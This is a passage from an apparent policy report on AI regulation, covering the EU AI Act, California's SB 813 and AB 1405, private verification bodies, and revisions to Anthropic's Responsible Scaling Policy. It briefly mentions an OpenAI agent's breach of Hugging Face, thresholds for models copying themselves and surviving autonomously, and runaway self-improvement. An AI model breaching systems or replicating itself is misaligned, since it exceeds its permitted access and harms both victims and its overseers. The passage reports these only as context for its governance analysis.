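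Broad rules on uses have done much worse. Colorado's 2024 AI Act was meant to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions about people. Legislators delayed and then replaced it. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill.

The EU AI Act allows a closer comparison because it regulates both uses and models. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and imposes duties on high-risk ones, including hiring, credit and critical infrastructure. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk uses but left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

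| Part of the Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | The same |

So the rules on uses were the ones delayed, even though they should have been easier to accept. The most likely reason is that they affect more people. A rule on hiring software applies to its maker and every employer that uses it, while few companies build general-purpose models. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that use-based rules also burden developers, because customers who face more paperwork will buy less AI.

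The European Commission blamed the delay partly on late technical standards, so resistance may not fully explain it. The two sets of rules also impose different requirements. Developers of general-purpose models mostly have to document and test their own products, and most of the leading developers already did some of this. SB 1047 also regulated models, but it went much further, and California's governor vetoed it.

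Developers of general-purpose models can show they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed it in 2025. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

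xAI's choice suggests that safety duties were not the hardest part for every company to accept. But companies had reportedly weakened each draft of the code, so the signatures are partly a measure of what they had already won. The first signatories included no major Chinese developer, although the Act also covers foreign models sold in the EU. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act and prove its compliance some other way.

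Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power is only a few months old, so it is too early to judge whether the Commission will use it against a large company.

### Letting private bodies regulate

Under private governance, the government sets goals and approves private organisations, which write the detailed standards and check whether developers meet them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out one version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Companies would have to buy regulation from a licensed private regulator of their choice. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check whether they achieved the required results.

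*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which developers that satisfy an approved private body are protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. If the developer of the AI used in the hospital attack held a certificate, the hospital could still sue the attacker but not the developer. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and that competing private bodies could try different approaches. These bodies could also pass safety information between developers, who risk breaking antitrust law if they share it directly.

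Whether developers volunteer depends on how much the protection is worth:

value of protection = chance of losing a misuse case × damages the company would actually pay

If a developer has a 1% chance each year of facing a $1 billion judgment, the protection is worth $10 million a year, enough to justify a $5 million certificate. This calculation works less well for the worst disasters, because a company with $20 billion cannot pay $100 billion in damages, so the last $80 billion of harm gives it no extra reason to join. The protection is also worth little if courts would rarely hold a developer responsible for a customer's crime.

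Open-model developers would find it harder to qualify because, as Ball acknowledges, they often can't monitor users or keep safeguards in place. He thought in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risks, but that this could change.

The protection can leave victims without compensation. The hospital might never find the attacker, and would then bear the whole loss. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) makes this objection to legal immunity in general, and adds that immunity removes a reason to be careful. Ball replies that the private body would hold developers to a heightened standard of care, but that depends on how well the body inspects them.

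### What California enacted

California's SB 813 began as a stronger version of Ball's idea. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the private regulators. The first draft covered more than misuse by customers. If a certified agent had broken into the hospital on its own, the developer could have used its certificate as a defence, which Ball's proposal would not have allowed.

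Legislators then removed the reward in stages. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a weaker legal presumption in the May 2025 version. The committee held the bill that year, and by January 2026 the summary in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) listed no protection from lawsuits.

| Version of SB 813 | Who would approve the private bodies | What a developer would gain in court |
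|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | A defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | A presumption of reasonable care, which the victim could try to disprove |
| January 2026 | A new AI safety commission | Nothing listed |
| September 2026, as signed | Government Operations Agency | The court can take an audit into account |

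The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for approving private "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. These organisations must have suitable expertise and be independent of the companies they assess. Hiring one is voluntary, and failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself make anyone liable. An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

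CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text of a companion law on auditors. From January 2029, anyone who audits whether an AI system's internal controls meet state law will have to register. Auditors may not assess their own work or audit a company where they held a relevant job in the past year. The agency can remove auditors who break the rules. The law covers only audits of compliance with state law, so a company could still hire an unregistered firm for a general safety test.

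SB 813 therefore keeps the approved private bodies from Ball's plan but drops most of the legal reward for using them. TechNet, a technology trade group, had complained in January that the bill lacked "clear incentives". The complaint was partly self-serving, since TechNet also opposed the bill for other reasons, but it was correct. A developer might still want a certificate to reassure customers or insurers.

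The changes made the bill easier to pass. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the January version but were not among the registered opponents in July, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the seven members of the proposed commission could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. The final law has working groups instead of a commission, and they must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The Senate passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7 and approved the last amendments by 37 to 0.

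Senator Jerry McNerney's law is mostly preparation for now, though his office calls it a landmark in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The Assembly committee found that California had never enacted a requirement for independent AI audits, although early versions of several laws, including SB 53, contained one. In a letter opposing AB 1405, a bill that would set standards for auditors, business groups had argued that there were almost no qualified auditors and no standards for them to follow.

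### Whether private regulators would compete to be lenient

The Dispatch asks whether private regulation of AI risks "another 2008". Before that year's financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the banks whose investments they rated and gave top ratings to many that later failed. Private AI regulators would face the same temptation to be lenient, because a developer could take its business to whichever regulator is easiest to satisfy.

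Developers could exploit the choice of regulator even if every regulator were honest. If each one caught 90% of unsafe models and their mistakes were independent, a developer that tried five would have a 41% chance of getting an unsafe model past at least one. The obvious remedy is to make developers disclose every attempt. AB 1405 requires an auditor to give its report to the company it audited but creates no general duty to send it to the state or publish it, so a company could keep a bad result to itself.

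SB 813 bars payments that depend on the result of an assessment. This stops the crudest form of bribery, but a verifier that fails a client can still lose next year's contract. Anthropic's October draft had the same weakness and would also have let evaluators certify themselves. California at least has a state agency approve evaluators. The original SB 813 would have let applicants audit their own independence and forbidden the Attorney General to change their plans.

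The rules on auditors changing jobs also became weaker. An early draft of AB 1405 would have barred an auditor from taking a job with a company within a year after auditing it. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

Hadfield and Clark rely more on results. A government that can measure how well each private regulator performs can withdraw the licence of a lax one. This should work for common harms such as fraud, but catastrophes are too rare to show which regulators are lax. A strict regulator might have ten clients that each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a year, and a lax one might have ten that each have a 1% chance. After five years, the strict regulator would have a 95% chance of a clean record, and the lax one would still have a 60% chance. For catastrophes, the government would have to measure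 something more frequent, such as how often outsiders get past the safeguards of certified models.

Under the first version of SB 813, a certificate from a careless regulator could have saved a developer from a ruinous lawsuit. The certificate is worth much less under the final law, so developers have less reason to look for a careless regulator. But they also have less reason to go to any regulator at all, which is a basic difficulty with voluntary schemes.

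Compulsory audits don't depend on rewarding companies for taking part. Illinois's SB 315 requires the largest frontier developers to hire outside auditors every year, give them the records they need and publish a summary of the auditors' findings. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, so some large companies will accept compulsory audits, at least ones that check whether they follow the law and their own safety plans.

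The Great American AI Act, the federal discussion draft of June 2026, would have gone further. It would have required developers to hire a verifier twice a year, and a federal centre would have licensed the verifiers, received their findings and suspended those that broke the rules. That would have made a failed audit much harder to hide, but developers would still have chosen their own verifier. Anthropic's proposals that month included paying evaluators from public or pooled funds. If evaluators had been paid this way and the centre had assigned them to developers, they would have had little to gain by being lenient.

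## Mild rules now, strict rules later

Governments can start with light duties, such as reporting, and agree in advance on what will trigger heavier ones. Supporters hope this approach will be as acceptable as mild rules and as protective as strict ones. It works only if the heavier duties take effect before the harm they are meant to prevent.

### Agreeing on a trigger

Under an if-then commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous ability, its developer must delay it until certain safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and now works at Anthropic, hoped it would attract people who did not share his estimate of the risk. Readers quote his early essays on the idea in their comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

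People who disagree about the danger can support the same agreement. Suppose the safeguards would cost a company $1 billion, but only if they were needed. A sceptic who thinks there is a 5% chance of that expects to pay $50 million, so signing seems cheap. Someone who puts the chance at 90% will sign because they expect real protection.

But the sceptic signed because he expected the strict rules never to take effect. If AI seems to gain the ability that triggers them, he will have a billion dollars at stake and a strong reason to argue that it hasn't.

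### Radical optionality

Governments could also use the waiting time to prepare. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) start from the possibility that AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, and a government that waits to find out will have no time to hire experts and set up secure ways of sharing information. Winter and Bullock therefore recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. In *Import AI 456*, Clark (2026) calls this a third way between regulating and not regulating.

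Their programme includes confidential reports to government, published safety policies, audits, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models and better security against theft. They would also recruit a "reserve corps" of private experts to advise in an emergency. The burden on companies would be small. Under a reporting rule that the American government proposed and later abandoned, they estimate that about five companies would each have sent an email every few months.

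Winter and Bullock think a measure can be worth paying for even if it has a 95% chance of achieving nothing. If it cost $1 billion, success would have to bring at least $20 billion in benefits, which is little compared with the damage from a catastrophe. But this argument supports almost any spending on AI safety, so it doesn't help a government choose between projects.

They also want agencies rather than legislatures to define which models a law covers, because agencies can update a definition faster. SB 1047, for example, set a cost threshold of $100 million. Months after the bill was vetoed, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research, but the bill's threshold would still have missed the model.

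The programme gives a government much more information than power to stop anything. Winter and Bullock deliberately left out broader emergency powers because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its opponents. They mention if-then rules as one promising design but do not draft any. A well-informed government might therefore have to ask Congress for the power to act just when it needed that power.

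This is a serious gap. They argue against overriding state laws too early partly because Congress rarely replaces what it removes, having passed only 27 laws in 2023. That is also a reason not to leave strict powers for later. Congress could reduce the problem by granting those powers now and letting an agency or court decide when the conditions for using them have been met.

Winter and Bullock argue that people who want a ban or a treaty should support preparation anyway, since in April 2026 neither had a realistic chance of becoming law soon. A halt would need inspectors and experts, but preparation is worth campaigners' effort only if it makes the later rules more likely.

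### The ozone treaties

The best-known success of this approach is the set of treaties protecting the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the layer. In 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty that committed them to research and cooperation but did not limit any chemical. They added limits in the Montreal Protocol and then tightened them.

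| Agreement | What industrialised countries had to do about the main CFCs |
|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, 1985 | Cooperate on research and monitoring |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Freeze consumption at 1986 levels from 1989, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and 50% from 1998 |
| London changes, 1990 | End consumption by 2000 |
| Copenhagen changes, 1992 | End consumption by 1996 |

The Montreal Protocol made it fairly easy to tighten its limits. Members had to review them in 1990 and at least every four years after that. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the members' consumption could deepen the cuts on chemicals already covered. The decision then bound every member without a new round of ratification. Adding new chemicals was harder because it needed a formal amendment, which each country could accept or refuse.

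The London amendments of 1990 added several chemicals to the Montreal Protocol's limits, including carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. They also created a fund to help pay for the change in developing countries, which had ten extra years to meet the limits. The protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Members could therefore use both payments and penalties to get other countries to join, and the basic theory of treaties suggests a deep agreement will need both.

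Winter and Bullock credit the Montreal Protocol with reversing the depletion of the ozone layer, although the layer is still recovering. The case shows that a treaty can begin with almost no obligations and become strict within five years. But the same design has done much less for the climate. Governments signed a framework convention on climate change in 1992. In 1997 they added the Kyoto Protocol, which Canada later left.

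CFCs were an easier problem than carbon or AI. A small number of companies made them, substitutes were available or within reach, and scientists could measure both the chemicals and the damage. In May 1985, two months after the Vienna Convention, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The harm built up gradually, so governments still had time to respond.

AI would leave less time to tighten the rules. The ozone treaties took a little over five years to get from the Vienna Convention to the London amendments, and a fixed compute threshold would be useless after that long. An AI treaty could copy the voting rule and the scheduled reviews, but the reviews would have to happen every few months. Members would also have to let a majority tighten limits on a technology that matters to their armed forces, which is much more to ask than giving a majority that power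 over refrigerants.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic adopted if-then commitments for itself in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). It modelled the policy loosely on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its models at the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it could do half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving on its own.

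Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before training a level 3 model, the company would have to make the model's weights hard for criminals to steal. Before releasing one, it would have to show that expert testers could not get the model to help cause a catastrophe. If its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, Anthropic would pause training or delay release. It also promised to define the tests for level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model.

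Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the policy's escape clause originally covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

The company also revised some promises shortly before they mattered. In March 2025 it dropped the commitment to define each level's tests ahead of time, because it had found that dangerous abilities don't appear in distinct groups. In May it activated its level 3 safeguards. The same month, it removed the requirement that those safeguards stop theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the main threat came from users who got around the model's restrictions. Both reasons are plausible, but the timing supports the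 complaint in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the requirements changed somewhat when they were inconvenient.

### What version 3.0 dropped

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The main changes appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind | Pause training or delay release | Delay only in certain cases that depend on competitors |
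| Protecting weights from hostile states | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Existing level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required |
| Plans for better safeguards | Fixed requirements at each level | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on |
| Reports on risk | Reports tied to particular thresholds | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

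Anthropic would still delay a model able to automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams if Anthropic clearly had no close competitor and could not make a strong case that the risk was contained. It would also delay such a model if every competitor had strong safety measures that Anthropic had not yet matched. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, the case that most worries people.

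Anthropic (2026) explains that its thresholds were harder to apply than expected, that governments had acted slowly, and that it could not meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, had judged the strongest level of protection against theft by states "currently not possible". In the policy itself, Anthropic adds that if one careful developer stopped, the least careful would set the pace.

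Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives a less flattering and therefore more convincing reason. He led the rewrite and says he had felt enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the abilities that would trigger a pause. He doesn't think Anthropic's judgements were unreasonable. But two weeks before the rewrite, the company had admitted that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Because a pause would halt its business, a company should not be the only judge of whether its models require one.

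Karnofsky says that the policy was never meant to make one company pause on its own, and that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it was. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The reader's complaint is fair, even though the escape clause was public.

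Williams and Freund at first viewed the rewrite mostly negatively but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They like the new risk reports, which also cover some models used only inside the company. They worry mainly that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work, and that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the extra reporting.

The lighter parts of the old policy worked. Karnofsky believes that without the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons. That work required many teams to cooperate, but the burden was manageable for the company. The parts that might have stopped development for years were dropped before anyone could test them. This is discouraging for a strategy that depends on the strict stage.

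Anthropic has since partly reversed course. In April it stated explicitly that it could still pause in other circumstances, and by July it was promising to "strongly consider" doing so, according to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It postponed training in November, which Amodei called an experiment, but seems to have done so on its own judgement rather than because of a trigger. Whether a company pauses has thus depended only loosely on whether it promised to.

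### Whether mild rules lead to strict ones

Supporters of starting with mild rules can point to how widely the first policy spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed Anthropic. California, New York and the EU then required such frameworks. Karnofsky has found that policymakers care a lot about whether a practice is feasible, so requiring something companies already do is much easier.

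State laws also show some signs of tightening. California required published frameworks in 2025, and Illinois added compulsory outside audits in 2026. The sequence fits the idea that light duties prepare the way for heavier ones. But Illinois is a different state and might have passed its law even without California's.

Critics reply that mild rules take up effort that could have gone into strict ones. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one reader estimates that around 60% of the AI safety community's people and money went into plans built on tests and conditional commitments. He thinks campaigners should have told policymakers directly that AI was moving too fast. Other readers dispute his figure, and one defender of the policy says he saw almost no political will to limit training. Another reader, who disagreed with the critic in 2023, now thinks the critic's view has held up better.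 None of this shows what a direct campaign would have achieved.

A mild federal law can also preempt stricter state laws, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have done on some subjects. Official approval can make dangerous work look safe, which some critics fear would happen under case-by-case licensing. Winter and Bullock argue against adopting strict rules too early because regulations are harder to change than people expect, but a weak rule can be just as hard to replace.

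Passing strict rules with a later starting date doesn't guarantee that they will take effect. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI only weeks before they were due to apply, and Colorado delayed and then replaced its 2024 act. The delay that gives companies time to comply also gives opponents time to remove the rules before anyone has benefited from them.

How much all this matters depends on whether the mild rule protects anyone in the meantime. Take the hypothetical rules from the start of this report, which cut risk by 80% and 20% where people obey them and cover 90% of the activity. Suppose the strict rule would have a 30% chance of passing later if no mild rule existed. If a mild rule is already in force and stays in force unless the strict one replaces it, the expected protection at that later date is:

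expected protection = 0.18 + 0.54 × chance that the strict rule passes

Without the mild rule, the figure would be 0.216. The mild rule could therefore reduce the strict rule's chance from 30% to about 7% before it did more harm than good. But if the mild rule gives no protection, because one unrestricted model is enough for a catastrophe, any reduction in that chance makes things worse. People who disagree about whether to start with a mild rule often do so because they disagree about which of these dangers they face.

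### How far acceptance has moved

Anthropic gave up waiting for political support in February 2026, when it dropped its promise and complained that discussions of safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". Some support arrived soon afterwards. Nine months later, members of Congress had proposed a power to block dangerous models, a kill switch and a ban on superintelligence, and Amodei was asking for a law that would let regulators stop training.

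An OpenAI agent's breach of Hugging Face in July was probably one cause, because it gave politicians a real event to talk about instead of a forecast. But the kill-switch bill followed OpenAI's disclosure so quickly that its sponsors had probably been working on it already. An incident may do more to help an existing proposal than to inspire a new one, which supports Winter and Bullock's advice to prepare early.

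Polls don't reliably show how much the public has changed its mind. Support for advance approval of certain AI systems was higher in a later survey than in January 2022, but surveys can differ for reasons other than a change of opinion. The November 2026 exit poll combined AI and data centres into one subject, so a voter angry about a data centre's electricity use could give the same answer as one who feared superintelligence. That answer doesn't show that either voter would give up a useful product or accept slower medical research.

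Much less has become binding. American frontier AI laws still come only from a few states and are mostly mild, and Anthropic can end its own delays at any time. Acceptance of strict rules after an incident can also fade, so a government may have only a short time to pass them.

### Whether a trigger can fire in time

A trigger has to fire well before a model becomes dangerous, because testing the model, deciding what to do and adding safeguards all take time. Anthropic's first policy allowed for this with a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which means training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If effective compute grows by a factor of r each year, the buffer needed is:

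buffer = r^(delay in months ÷ 12)

Frontier training compute has grown about fourfold a year, and common estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to tenfold a year. Together they imply that effective compute grows 12-fold to 40-fold a year.

| Delay between trigger and action | Buffer at 12 times a year | Buffer at 40 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9 times | 2.5 times |
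| 6 months | 3.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 12 months | 12 times | 40 times |
| 30 months, as between Vienna and Montreal | 500 times | 10,000 times |

A sixfold buffer would therefore last about six to nine months. That might be enough for a company with its safeguards nearly ready or an agency that already has the power to act, but it is not enough for a legislature that starts writing a law when the trigger is reached. These figures also depend on danger rising predictably with effective compute. Anthropic removed the fixed buffer in 2024 because the science of testing was not advanced enough to set a number with confidence. According to Anthropic (2026), the company's tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer.

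Even a test done in time may not show whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, Karnofsky said the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish.

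A rule can take effect either when a developer fails to show that a model is safe or when somebody shows that it is dangerous. The first kind takes effect early enough to prevent harm, but it may do so often, and sceptics will then no longer see it as a small concession. The second kind is easier to defend in public but may take effect too late. Anthropic used the first kind for its own safeguards and hoped to persuade governments with the same thresholds, but governments wanted something closer to the second.

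Automated AI research is even harder to use as a trigger. Anthropic has revised that threshold twice since February and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles slow it equally, keeping overall progress steady. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may continue. But a company could depend heavily on AI to build its next models without crossing the threshold, and progress could jump if the other obstacles disappeared.

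Fixed dates for stricter rules, like those for cutting CFCs, avoid arguments about whether a trigger has been met, but they don't allow for a sudden advance in AI. Governments could combine dates and triggers by having a stricter duty start on a set date unless an independent body finds it unnecessary. Companies would then have a reason to produce evidence of safety instead of disputing evidence of danger.

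Waiting for a warning is most reasonable with cyberattacks, because a serious but limited attack can come before a disastrous one. The Hugging Face breach was such a warning. A biological attack might come without one, and a company might notice runaway self-improvement only after it had begun. For these dangers, the stricter rules would have to start while the evidence was still unclear, which is when companies have the strongest case for refusing them.
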